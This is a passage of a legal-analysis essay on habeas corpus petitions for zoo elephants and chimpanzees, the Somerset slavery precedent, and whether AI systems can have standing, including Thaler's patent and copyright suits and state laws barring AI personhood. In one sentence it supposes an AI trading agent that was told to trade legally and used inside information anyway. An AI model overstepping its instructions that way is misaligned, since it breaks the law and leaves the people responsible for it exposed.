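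Judge Rowan Wilson dissented, arguing that courts had already used habeas corpus to test confinements that existing law allowed, and that asking whether Happy was a "person" avoided the issue. Judge Jenny Rivera also dissented, arguing that Happy was still confined even if her conditions were comfortable.

Fahey had voted to hear the appeal, but he reached the retirement age of 70 before the case was argued, and his successor joined the majority. Happy would have lost four to three even with his vote.

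### Colorado, Michigan and Hawaii

Outside New York, the results have been more one-sided. Connecticut's appeals court rejected petitions for circus elephants in 2019 and 2020, and California's courts rejected one for three elephants in a Fresno zoo.

The Colorado case concerned Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five elderly African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. In January 2025 the state's supreme court ruled 6–0 that elephants had no standing to seek a writ of habeas corpus because they were not persons, however sophisticated their minds. Colorado Lawyer's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) lists the decision under both standing and habeas corpus. The court also counted the Nonhuman Rights Project's record against the group. Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren't Persons* quotes the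 court's remark that judges had denied every earlier petition for the same or very similar reasons.

In Michigan the Project filed a 109-page complaint for seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo, a private roadside zoo in the village of Wallace. It alleged that they spent the winter indoors and that one of them, Louie, had lived alone for at least half his life. The trial judge denied the petition without a hearing. On 17 October 2025 three appeal judges unanimously agreed with him.

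On 17 July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to review the decision, saying only that it was not persuaded that it should. Welch, the only justice to record a dissent, said that the court should have heard the case, but did not say that the chimpanzees should win. In August the Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to reconsider. Its *Plaintiff-Appellant's Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) argues that the appeal judges' opinion was already doing damage elsewhere, since a Hawaii court had relied on it and lawyers had cited it against elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo, whose case was on appeal. With repeated filing, a loss in one case can be used against animals in others, even when each animal's case starts afresh.

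The Hawaii suit concerns two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, Mari (aged 51) and Vaigai (aged 41). A trial judge dismissed it in 2024, and the state's Intermediate Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in January 2026. Presiding Judge Hiraoka held that elephants were not persons under Hawaii's habeas corpus statute, that the statute had replaced the common-law writ, and that the common-law writ covered only persons in any case. The other two judges, writing separately on this part of the case, expressed some sympathy for the elephants but said that the legislature had limited the writ to persons.

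The Hawaii Supreme Court then agreed to hear the case. Hawaiʻi State Judiciary's *Oral Arguments Schedule* (2026) lists two questions: whether the statute replaced the common-law writ and, if not, whether that writ applies to animals such as Mari and Vaigai. Five judges heard argument on 9 November 2026 in a school theatre, before about 500 students. Angarone's *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity* (2026) reports that the Project's lawyer asked the court to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing on whether they could go free, so a win would not by itself free them. No decision had appeared by early December 2026.

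### Cecilia and the Latin American cases

A habeas corpus petition for an animal has succeeded in Argentina. Cecilia, a chimpanzee at the zoo in Mendoza, had been living alone in a concrete enclosure since her companions died. An association of animal-rights lawyers petitioned on her behalf, and in November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted the writ. She declared Cecilia a nonhuman subject of rights and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where Cecilia arrived the following April.

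The provincial government had argued that the writ applied only to humans. Mauricio answered that Argentine law offered no other procedure for an animal in Cecilia's position, and that she was giving Cecilia the rights proper to her species, not human rights. She also relied on a clause of the Argentine constitution that protects the environment and the nation's natural heritage. American judges in these cases had no similar text to use.

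The decision is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Argentina has a civil-law system, in which most law comes from codes and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Both sides had also agreed to the transfer by the end, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning. Mauricio might well have ruled the same way over the zoo's objection, but an American zoo that expected to lose would appeal.

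Other Latin American cases have gone less smoothly. In 2005 a Brazilian judge agreed to consider a petition for a chimpanzee named Suíça, who died before the judge could rule. In Colombia one chamber of the supreme court granted the writ in 2017 to Chucho, a spectacled bear in a zoo. Another chamber overturned that decision within weeks, and the constitutional court sided with the zoo in 2020. In 2022 Ecuador's constitutional court held that wild animals have rights, in a case about a woolly monkey called Estrellita, who had already died. Ecuador's constitution, however, expressly gives rights to nature.

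### Do rights require duties?

The Albany court gave the most philosophical of the grounds for refusal in 2014. It held that society grants rights in return for responsibilities, so a being that cannot take on responsibilities cannot have rights. Ackerman made the same argument from older sources. He quoted Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that people cannot make covenants with beasts because beasts do not understand speech, and William Blackstone, who wrote that anyone who enters society gives up part of his natural liberty and agrees to obey its laws.

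The obvious reply is that babies and people in a coma have no legal duties either, a point Fahey made in 2018 and Welch repeated in 2026. A parent can seek habeas corpus for an infant, and no judge asks whether the infant has duties to society. Conversely, companies have many legal duties but cannot be imprisoned.

The philosophers Gary Comstock, Peter Singer and Adam Lerner also told the Michigan court that it had misunderstood the social contract. According to Welch's account of their brief, they argued that no classical writer in that tradition derived basic rights from the ability to bear duties, and that Locke thought people had rights before there was any government. Blackstone's view poses a problem for both sides. He called natural liberty a right inherent in us by birth, so it can't be a reward for obeying the law. But he attributed it to man as a free agent who can tell good from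 evil, and few scientists would describe a chimpanzee that way.

The 2014 ruling also cited a source that contained a mistake. The court quoted *Black's Law Dictionary*, which cited the jurist John Salmond for the view that a person is a being capable of "rights and duties". The Project looked up Salmond's treatise and found that he had written "rights or duties", and the dictionary's editor agreed to correct the entry. The judges had treated the definition as support, though neither version was binding on them.

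Courts have answered the point about babies by looking at the species as a whole. The majority in Happy's case said that humans as a species can accept legal duties, whereas animals cannot, "neither individually nor collectively". A baby then qualifies as a member of the human species. An advantage of this rule is that judges never have to examine a disabled person's abilities before protecting his liberty. But it abandons the original argument that rights depend on duties, because an individual who can never bear a duty still has the right on the basis of species alone. Fahey made this point in 2018.

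### Does "person" mean human?

Judges can rely on the ordinary meaning of "person" without considering duties. Hawaii's statute makes habeas corpus available when "persons" are unlawfully restrained, and Hiraoka thought no normal reader would take that to include an elephant. He pointed to other Hawaii statutes that mention persons and animals separately. He also cited a 1980 decision about a man charged with stealing a dolphin. The court held that the dolphin was not a person whose protection might excuse the crime.

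The Project replies that the law already uses "person" for things that are not human, such as companies. But legislatures have usually said so when they extended the word beyond humans. Michigan has a statute providing that "person" may include corporations, but none that extends the word to chimpanzees.

The Project has a better reply, that habeas corpus is older than these statutes, so their wording governs only procedure and judges must look to the common law to see whom the writ protects. Hiraoka rejected this argument. Ackerman accepted most of it, because Michigan's constitution preserves the common-law writ and no statute can narrow it. But he found that the common law classed animals as property, relying on Blackstone and two nineteenth-century Michigan decisions, one about taking wild animals for food and the other about the ownership of dogs.

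Welch objected that neither decision concerned habeas corpus or addressed whether an owned animal could ever receive the writ. That seems right. The old cases prove that people could own animals, which the Project does not deny. No court had ever granted the writ to an animal, which is less surprising than it sounds because hardly anyone had asked. But without a precedent, the Project is asking courts to change the law, not merely to apply it.

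Ackerman also wrote that an exception for intelligent animals had no natural limit, and he quoted the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that even a dog knows the difference between being stumbled over and being kicked. The Project can answer that it has sued only for species with strong evidence of autonomy, and that judges routinely draw lines based on evidence. Still, it describes its purpose as winning legal rights for nonhuman animals in general, so a zoo or a farmer has good reason to expect further cases.

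### Is a sanctuary a release?

In Kiko's case, the Rochester court objected that habeas corpus ends a detention, whereas the Project wanted to replace one detention with another. The Colorado court later used the same reasoning as an additional ground, and Hiraoka adopted it in a footnote. He said that the Project had not sought the elephants' release into the wild. His two colleagues, however, noted that the petition mentioned a "rewilding" facility in Asia as well as sanctuaries in the United States and Brazil.

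Courts have often used the writ to move someone from one kind of custody to another, especially in child custody disputes. A child moved from one relative to another does not go free as Somerset did. Michigan's statute, as Ackerman sets it out, defines "prisoner" to include a child whose custody is in dispute, and lets the judge commit the prisoner to any individual he or she thinks proper. Fahey's 2018 opinion made a similar argument from New York cases about prisoners in mental hospitals.

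This is a good answer to the claim that the writ can never produce a transfer, but the Project's own case still has a difficulty. The Project says that the detention itself is wrong, yet it supports that claim with complaints about conditions and wants the animals to spend the rest of their lives in a better enclosure. In Hawaii it stresses that the enclosure covers only 1.5 acres, which makes the dispute look like one about welfare. The Project would say that a sanctuary gives an elephant as much liberty as she can safely have. That is probably true, but a judge must then decide how much liberty is enough.

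### Should judges leave it to the legislature?

In many of these rulings, the judges told the Project to ask lawmakers instead. The two concurring judges in Hawaii made this point most fully, noting that the state's legislature had already passed laws against cruelty and harsh confinement, and so was plainly able to balance the interests of people and animals. At the November hearing, the city's lawyer, Patricia Sendao, said the Project wanted "a sweeping pronouncement that fundamentally alters our laws regarding animal welfare", according to blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026).

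The argument for leaving the question to legislatures has force. A court hears two parties in a case about two elephants, but its ruling could affect every zoo and laboratory in the state. A legislature can take evidence from all of them, protect some species and not others, give owners time to adjust, and fund the sanctuaries. Lord Mansfield had similarly advised the West Indian merchants in 1772 to apply to Parliament.

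The Nonhuman Rights Project answers that judges created the common law and remain responsible for it. Its motion in Michigan lists rules that the state's supreme court abolished without waiting for lawmakers. In 1960, for example, the court let a wife sue for the loss of her husband's companionship after he was injured, as husbands could already do when their wives were injured. Blackstone's account of marriage had stood in the way, and the court called reliance on such authorities "blind adherence to worn-out precedent". The Project argues that new knowledge about chimpanzees should count just as medical advances did when the court dropped other rules.

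These examples prove that the court had the power to act. They are less helpful on whether it should have done so, because none of those reforms created a class of nonhuman claimants. The stronger complaint is that Michigan's appeal judges said only the state's supreme court could make such a change, and the supreme court then declined, in a single sentence, to hear the case. The appeal judges did also explain why they would not have made the change themselves. Even Welch ended her dissent by noting that the legislature could reconsider its animal-welfare laws.

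Lawmakers have done little so far. In 2023, with the Nonhuman Rights Project's support, the city council of Ojai, a small California town with no elephants, passed an ordinance recognising that elephants have a right to liberty.

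## Whether Somerset's case supports a nonhuman claimant

The Nonhuman Rights Project cites Somerset's case as law, not just as an inspiring story. Stein and Wise (2015), in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Petition for Habeas Corpus*, argued for the laboratory chimpanzees Hercules and Leo that the ruling is part of New York law. The state had adopted the English common law as it stood before 19 April 1775, and Lord Mansfield had freed Somerset nearly three years before that date. The Project's argument from his ruling runs roughly as follows:

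1. Somerset was legally a thing, because his master held him as property.
2. Mansfield still issued the writ and made the captor justify the detention.
3. Common-law judges may extend the writ's protection as knowledge and moral standards change.
4. Chimpanzees and elephants are autonomous, so a judge may do for them what Mansfield did for Somerset.

Stein and Wise concluded from this that the judge should declare Hercules and Leo persons with a right to liberty. They argued that she should at least assume, without deciding, that the two could be persons, and order the university to give a legally sufficient reason for holding them. They cited In re Tom (1810), a New York case in which judges issued the writ for a man held as a slave who said that his owner had already freed him.

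New York's adoption of English law helps the chimpanzees Hercules and Leo less than it seems to, because on the usual narrow reading of Somerset's case, Mansfield held only that a master could not take a slave out of the country by force. No one was planning to send the chimpanzees abroad.

New York's highest court split over the Somerset argument in the case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, DiFiore (2022) called the analogy between enslaved people and elephants "an odious comparison with concerning implications". Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera relied on the argument in their dissents.

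### Was Somerset a thing?

The ship's captain, John Knowles, stated in his return that slaves were goods and chattels under the laws of Virginia and Jamaica. English authorities disagreed about whether that was also true in London. In practice, people held as slaves in England did things that property could not do. Katherine Auker complained to magistrates about her master and got some relief. Thomas Lewis testified against the man who claimed to own him. Ten years before Somerset's release, Lord Northington had said that a Black servant could have habeas corpus if his master confined him. Van Cleve's term "near slavery" also describes a person who has some rights, though few.

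Even laws that fully accepted slavery treated slaves as more than things. Somerset's lawyer said that Virginia allowed a master to cut off part of a slave's foot for trying to escape. Punishing a man for running away presupposes that he has a duty to stay, and anyone with legal duties is to that extent a legal person. Under the much older Code of Hammurabi, a slave who struck a free man could lose an ear. Wilson cites the code to show how long people regarded slavery as legitimate, but it also shows that lawmakers held slaves responsible for their actions.

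Judge Matthew Ackerman went further in the Michigan chimpanzee case, writing that the chimpanzees "are not analogous to slaves or women" (quoted in Pluta 2025), because both groups were human beings whom the legal tradition recognised as persons. This overstates how consistently the law recognised them. The owners of the Zong claimed insurance for drowned captives as lost cargo. Rivera cites the case of Standing Bear, a Native American leader, in which the federal government argued as late as 1879 that Native Americans were not persons under the law. The government lost, but the ordinary meaning of "person" included Standing Bear, and it counts against an elephant.

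Somerset was therefore property for some purposes and a person for others, if he was property in England at all. This weakens the Project's first premise but does not defeat it, because animals now have a mixed status too. DiFiore agreed that the law does not treat them as equivalent to objects, and listed New York statutes against torturing, neglecting and abandoning them. Wilson replied that these protections are far greater than the rights of enslaved people in England or America, "who had none". That is wrong about England, as Auker's complaint shows. Auker could also make the complaint herself, while an animal depends on a prosecutor to act.

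### What Mansfield assumed

Knowles obeyed the writ and gave ownership as his reason for holding Somerset, so Mansfield did not have to decide whether a slave could have habeas corpus. UK Human Rights Blog's *Slaves, animals and Lord Mansfield* (2015) says instead that Somerset's owner answered that the writ did not apply, because Somerset was property and not a man. If that were accurate, Mansfield would have had to decide the question, and his ruling would be a strong precedent for the Project.

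Stein and Wise are therefore right that Mansfield assumed, rather than decided, that Somerset could have the writ. But nobody had raised the point, which limits how far Stein and Wise can rely on his assumption. Wilson makes a similar objection to the majority's use of old cases about owning animals. He says they "cannot be taken to resolve something never at issue", and the same applies to Somerset's case.

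Judges had already issued habeas corpus for slaves before Somerset's case, including for Lewis in 1770, so Mansfield did not extend the writ to a new class of people in 1772. Wilson, drawing on the historian Paul Halliday, describes earlier writs that Mansfield had granted for slaves whom the navy had forced into service. These were meant to return the men to their masters, much as masters used the writ to recover runaway apprentices. Wilson cites this practice to show that judges could use habeas corpus to move someone from one kind of custody to another. It also shows that a judge who issued the writ for a slave was not declaring him free, or even saying he had a right to be free.

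The ruling did not make Somerset a person either, because Mansfield discharged him without saying what other rights he had.

In re Tom is a narrower precedent than Stein and Wise suggest. Slavery was still lawful in New York in 1810, but if Tom's owner had freed him, he was a free man under the existing law. The judges needed only to assume that his account might be true. The lawyers for the chimpanzees Hercules and Leo had no such disputed fact to prove and were asking the judge to assume a new rule of law.

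### Who else the writ can protect

The majority in Happy's case accepted part of the third premise. DiFiore agreed that the writ was flexible and that judges had used it for human beings whose rights established law did not yet properly acknowledge. Wilson's examples about wives and children support this point better than Somerset's case does. In 1774 Mansfield heard a dispute over Anne Bissell, a six-year-old whose mother had fled with her from an abusive husband. Mansfield acknowledged the father's common-law right to custody, but said he would do what appeared best for the child, and Anne went to a school where both parents could visit her.

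This case helps the Project because Mansfield did depart from the usual rule, and the remedy was a transfer to a better place rather than outright release. Wilson's example of Lady Rawlinson is less useful. Her husband kidnapped her as she left church, and the judges ordered her release. But they accepted that a husband had power to restrain his wife, and freed her because the couple had made a deed of separation.

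All these claimants were human, and their cases fit both a rule that protects human beings and a rule that protects autonomous beings. A judge therefore cannot choose between the rules by reading the cases. Rivera complains that the majority reasoned in a circle, giving humans a right to liberty because they are humans. She has a point, since DiFiore limits the right to humans mostly without defending that limit. Stein and Wise call a rule based on species alone discrimination, and argue that the test should be autonomy.

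Somerset's case does not make autonomy the test for habeas corpus. Nine primatologists gave evidence about chimpanzees' minds in the case of Hercules and Leo, but nobody had to give Mansfield evidence about Somerset's intelligence. Somerset's godparents needed only to show that a captain was holding him on a ship. This fits DiFiore's view that a prisoner's right to the writ does not depend on his mental abilities.

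Wilson tries to avoid the problem by saying that personhood is irrelevant. "Happy is an elephant," he writes, and the question is whether judges should give an elephant this particular right. That is clearer than calling her a person, but it makes Somerset's case less important, because the decision then depends on what elephants are like and how people ought to treat them, which Mansfield's ruling doesn't cover.

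### Positive law on the owner's side

Mansfield remarked that slavery was so odious that only positive law could support it. This looks useful to the Project, because if confining an autonomous animal is also odious, the owner should have to point to a statute or an ancient custom that allows it.

Unfortunately for the Project, an animal's owner can usually cite local law to justify holding it. People have owned animals for as long as there has been a common law, and DiFiore cited a New York statute that recognises private ownership of wildlife. The Project did not dispute that the Bronx Zoo complied with every law on elephant care. A zoo director who had to file a return would therefore be in the position of a jailer in Jamaica in 1772, who could have cited local law, rather than that of Knowles, who could not.

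Wilson replies that judges have used habeas corpus against confinements that positive law allowed. His main American example is the Lemmon case. Juliet Lemmon was travelling from Virginia to Texas with eight slaves when she stopped in New York, and Louis Napoleon, a free Black abolitionist, petitioned for their release. Judge Elijah Paine freed them, and New York's highest court upheld his decision in 1860. Wilson points out that DiFiore herself had recently called Paine "courageous" and "heroic".

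Her praise for Paine is awkward for the majority, but the case does not prove Wilson's point. A New York statute already freed slaves whom an owner had voluntarily brought into the state. Paine added that nobody could own a slave by the law of nature, but the statute was enough to free them. Their enslavement rested on Virginia law, as Somerset's had. In the 1860 appeal, Judge William Wright repeated Mansfield's view that only positive law could sustain slavery. Neither court freed anyone whose detention the local law authorised, which is what the Project usually wants a judge to do for an elephant.

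The Project might do better to rely on the version of Mansfield's judgment in which slavery "must be construed strictly". A judge who read animal ownership statutes the same way could find that permission to own a chimpanzee does not include permission to keep him alone in a small cage. This might have helped Tommy, a caged chimpanzee. It would have helped Happy less, because when New York banned the use of elephants in entertainment acts, the legislature considered accredited zoos like the Bronx Zoo and exempted them. A case about the size of a cage would also be a dispute over conditions, which the Project has tried to avoid.

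### The objection that the comparison demeans people

Wilson begins his dissent with the history of Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited behind bars in its monkey house in 1906. Attendance doubled, but protests by African American ministers forced his release. He never got home, and several years later he killed himself. The zoo apologised while Happy's case was in progress.

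White people had long likened Black people to animals to excuse mistreating them. According to Wilson's summary, the scholar Luis Rodrigues describes how this "animalization" helped to justify slavery and kept white people from empathising with the enslaved. A comparison meant to help animals can revive the insult. The legal scholar Angela Harris discusses a campaign that the charity PETA ended in 2005, after critics accused it of comparing the treatment of animals with that of enslaved Black people. The NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, asked whether PETA was saying that racists should go on lynching Black people as long as butchers killed animals for meat. Harris also thinks such campaigns make people from the communities they offend reluctant to support animal rights.

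Wilson largely accepts the objection. He writes that the comparison trivialises slavery, and that nobody should equate the suffering of animals with that of enslaved people. DiFiore thinks this makes matters worse, because both dissenters acknowledge the danger of the comparison and rely on it anyway.

Rivera replied that nobody was equating enslaved people with elephants. She was making the historical point that the writ was available to people even when the law refused to recognise their full humanity. On this account, the two cases share a procedure, in which someone asks a judge to make an owner justify a confinement.

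This is a fair defence of the argument about procedure, but advocates for animals often go beyond it. Stein and Wise wrote that the law classes Hercules and Leo as things for "the illegitimate end of enslaving them", which compares the wrongs as well as the procedures. Wilson similarly writes that Benga and Happy "both suffered greatly" from confinement, before warning readers not to equate such suffering.

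The comparison also leaves out much of what was wrong with treating Somerset as a chattel. A law that did so ignored the obvious fact that he was a man. A judge who refuses a writ of habeas corpus to a chimpanzee does not make that mistake, because a chimpanzee is not human. Justice Elizabeth Welch, dissenting in the Michigan Supreme Court, noted that the Nonhuman Rights Project does not claim otherwise. Confining chimpanzees may still be a serious wrong, but the case for that has to rest on what chimpanzees are like.

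The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes an argument of this kind in *Amicus Curiae Brief on Behalf of Professor Martha Nussbaum* (2026), which asked the Michigan court to consider what a chimpanzee must be able to do to flourish, and whether a zoo allows it. She suggests that a judge could protect climbing and toolmaking for chimpanzees without giving chickens the same rights, because chickens have different abilities. She lists no slavery case among her authorities. Her approach avoids the offensive comparison but gives up whatever help Somerset's case provides as precedent.

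### Hearing the claim first

Somerset's case does help the Project in one respect, which is the order in which Mansfield dealt with the questions. He required the captor to justify the detention and ruled on that justification without first making Somerset prove that he was a free man or a legal person. The judges treated Stewart's claim of ownership as a reason for the detention that they had to assess, not as a bar to the case. Ackerman, by contrast, treated the chimpanzees' property status as a ground for denying them a hearing.

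In 2015, Justice Barbara Jaffe ordered Stony Brook University to justify detaining the chimpanzees Hercules and Leo, but she did not declare them persons. This was roughly what Stein and Wise had asked for.

DiFiore feared that even one ruling for an elephant would bring a flood of petitions. Wilson answered that few writs had followed Somerset's release. Only two enslaved people gained their freedom in habeas corpus proceedings the following year, both through settlements. The precedent offers limited reassurance, because few enslaved people in 1773 had anyone to bring a case for them, whereas the Nonhuman Rights Project exists to bring cases for animals.

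Mansfield's example also does not oblige a judge to hear every claim. The authorities on slavery conflicted in 1772, so Somerset might well have been entitled to his freedom, but a judge who is certain that no animal can have the writ has little reason to require an answer. Ackerman's court took that view, and CBS News' *Chimpanzees don't have human rights, must stay in Michigan zoo, court rules* reports that the owners of the DeYoung Family Zoo did not have to defend the confinement. If the judges had followed Mansfield and required an answer, the owners would probably have replied that the chimpanzees were their lawful property, which might well have been enough under Michigan law.

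## The legal standing of AI systems today

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim. In the American federal courts, a claimant must normally show that it has itself suffered an injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. Someone who hears that a company has cheated a stranger cannot sue the company, however strong the evidence.

Standing is separable from liability and moral status, as well as from personhood. A company has standing and liability, though hardly anyone thinks it has moral status. A ship can be liable, since a creditor can have a court sell it, but it never sues anyone. New Zealand's Whanganui River has "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person", according to the statute as quoted by Quartz. Human guardians act for it, and parliament did not have to decide whether a river has experiences. Most people think dogs have moral status,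 but dogs have no standing.

The law has also imposed liability on people while denying them standing. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) cites United States v Amy (1859), in which Chief Justice Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" who could be punished under a federal law against stealing mail. Two years earlier, in Dred Scott's case, Taney had held that Black Americans could not sue in federal court as citizens. A legislature could likewise make AI systems liable for harm without letting them sue.

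### The position in late 2026

No AI system can sue in its own right. Liebman found no court or jurisdiction that had recognised one as a person, apart from Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen. The government never released a document supporting the announcement, which was probably a publicity stunt. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also reports that no AI system has legal personhood.

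Claimants cannot sue an AI system either, so they sue the people and companies behind it. For example, Kaste (2026) reports in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* that families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada have sued OpenAI over the killer's conversations with ChatGPT. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Kaste there was "a hole in the law" for AI agents that do things nobody authorised. If an agent with a bank account was told to trade legally but used inside information anyway, a court might struggle to find a human at fault.

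*Law at the Speed of AI* argues against filling that gap with AI personhood, because a legal person must be punishable and an AI system can't be jailed. But companies can't be jailed either, and courts regularly fine them. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) suggests that a judge could cut off a lawbreaking agent's access to money or computing power, which it would need to pursue its goals. The article acknowledges that it is unknown whether this would change how an agent behaves.

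AI agents may soon have practical reasons to use the courts. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that buys market data for a company, never receives it, and sues to enforce the contract. Under present law the claimant would be the company, because it lost the money, and the agent would have no standing even if it wrote the entire complaint.

### Stephen Thaler's suits

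The nearest thing to a test-case programme for AI is the work of Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist. He applied for patents in many countries on inventions that he attributed to his AI system, DABUS, and he tried to register the copyright in a picture that he said another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own. (Some accounts treat the two systems as one.)

The patent cases depended on the meaning of the word "inventor". In Thaler v Vidal (2022), the Federal Circuit, the American appeal court for patents, held that an inventor must be human because the Patent Act calls the inventor an "individual". The UK Supreme Court read the British statute the same way in December 2023. In Australia, a federal judge ruled in Thaler's favour in July 2021, holding that an inventor could be a thing, but five appeal judges reversed the decision the following April. South Africa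 granted him a patent in 2021, though its patent office does not examine applications in depth.

The copyright case was better designed as a test. Thaler named the machine as the sole author of the picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and conceded that no human had contributed creatively, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter 2026*. The Copyright Office therefore could not decide the case on an easier ground, such as finding that Thaler had made the picture himself. The Office refused to register the picture, and a federal trial judge upheld the refusal in August 2023.

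In March 2025 the federal appeal court in Washington, D.C., held that the Copyright Act requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The judges relied on other provisions of the Act that make little sense for a machine, including those that measure the length of a copyright by the author's lifetime and provide for the author's widow or widower.

Thaler then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The federal government's lawyers urged it to refuse, while groups on both sides of the debate wanted a ruling (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). The Court declined without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal ended Thaler's case and left the appeal court's ruling in place, but the justices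 could still take up the question in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

None of these suits tested whether an AI system has interests. Thaler was the claimant every time, and he had standing because an official had refused something he had applied for. If he had won, he would have owned the patents and the copyright, and his machines would only have been named on a form. Even naming them was a smaller part of his case by the end, when he asked the Supreme Court whether anyone could copyright a work that an AI system had produced without a traditional human author. His suits resemble the old actions of trover, in which an owner sued over a slave as his property and no one represented the slave's interests.

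The courts also ruled on narrow grounds. They interpreted the words "inventor" and "author" in particular statutes, and a legislature could change those words without deciding anything about machine minds. A judge who accepted that DABUS was conscious would still have had to decide whether it was an "individual" under the Patent Act. The rulings are therefore weak authority against a claim brought for an AI's own benefit, though a lawyer opposing such a claim would cite them.

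Technology companies have come closer to claiming rights for AI output, but for their own benefit. Character.AI, sued over a teenager's suicide, argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers" (quoted in Ehrett 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*). If the defence had succeeded, it would have protected the company from damages without benefiting the chatbot.

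### State laws against AI personhood

Some American legislatures have acted against AI personhood without waiting for a court to consider it. AI Frontiers reported in September 2026 that lawmakers in twelve states had introduced bills against it since 2022, and that four of the bills had become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

Idaho's governor signed the first state law denying personhood to AI in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had first proposed a bill that said "animals", which includes human beings, and that could have denied personhood to companies as "inanimate objects". She corrected both problems in a second bill.

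Nichols told colleagues that the farm industry was worried about rights for livestock. As her example about AI, she said that the robots in a brothel planned for Houston were about to get workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this. The business would have had little reason to propose it, since it would then have had to pay the robots.

Utah's statute is more thorough. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars any "governmental entity" from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence or in ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include courts. "Legal personhood" covers the rights and obligations of an individual and of any other legal person, so the ban extends to a limited status like a company's.

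Walt Brooks, who sponsored the Utah law, said that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon, and he cited the habeas corpus petition for Happy, the elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The Nonhuman Rights Project lost that case, but the petition still helped to provoke a law that now also hinders claims for AI systems. Klarman described the same kind of backlash, on a much larger scale, after *Brown*.

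The other two laws are narrower than people often suppose. North Dakota's began as a ban on legal personhood for AI, but Liebman found that legislators removed the prohibition before passing it, leaving a general definition of "person" for use in reading the state's statutes. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) nonetheless described the law as a ban.

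Tennessee's bill shrank in a similar way. The original would also have defined "life" and "natural person". According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate cut it to a statement that "person" in the Tennessee Code does not include artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. The House passed its version by 93 votes to 2, and FastDemocracy records that the measure became law in April 2026. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors had pointed to robot chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and tragic incidents involving AI.

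Several of the newer bills would also settle by statute whether AI is conscious. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and bar them from owning property or serving as company officers. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told Kaste that the human must remain responsible before the court. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

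Missouri and Wisconsin have considered similar declarations, and Wisconsin's bill would also have barred AI systems from marrying. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 to pass a bill that its sponsor presented as a way to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. None of these bills was among the four that AI Frontiers counted as law in September.

The best argument for these laws is that AI personhood could let companies escape blame for harm their systems cause. If a court could hold only the AI system liable, and the system owned nothing, the victim would collect nothing. Ehrett makes this argument and wants courts to treat AI as a tool whose makers are liable under ordinary product-liability law. But a legislature that made AI systems liable could keep their makers liable too. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* notes that the law can already hold several parties responsible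 for one harm. A ban is therefore only one way to avoid the problem, which would come from a badly drafted personhood law.

The benefit of the declarations about consciousness is less clear, because a company's liability for its chatbot does not depend on whether the chatbot feels anything. The Regulatory Review accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but it cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, which would keep the protection against blame-shifting and make lawmakers look at the science again.

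### What a statutory bar does to a common-law petition

The Nonhuman Rights Project has usually relied on the common law, and a petition for an AI system would probably have to do the same, since no statute gives an AI system a right to sue. But a statute overrides the common law, so a judge in Utah would have to reject such a petition even if every argument in it were convincing.

In Somerset's case, Mansfield looked first at whether the owner could justify holding Somerset. Utah's statute barring legal personhood for AI reverses that order, because a court can dismiss an AI system's claim over its status before the owner has to justify anything. The statute does not authorise any particular treatment of AI systems, as the colonial slave codes did for slaves, but it prevents an AI system from suing over how it is treated.

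Utah's statute formally bars both the legislature and the courts from recognizing AI systems as legal persons. It does little to constrain the legislature, because a later legislature can repeal it. Judges cannot, and according to AI Frontiers, the main effect of such laws is to restrict judges, since AI systems had no rights to lose.

A statutory definition of "person" leaves more room for argument than an outright ban. Tennessee's definition applies to the word as the state's code uses it, so a petitioner could argue that it does not affect a writ that judges created. A similar argument failed in Hawaii's appeal court but did better in Michigan, whose constitution protects the common-law writ from statutes. In a state with such a constitution, a petitioner could challenge even an outright ban, but would then have to show that the common-law writ could protect a machine.

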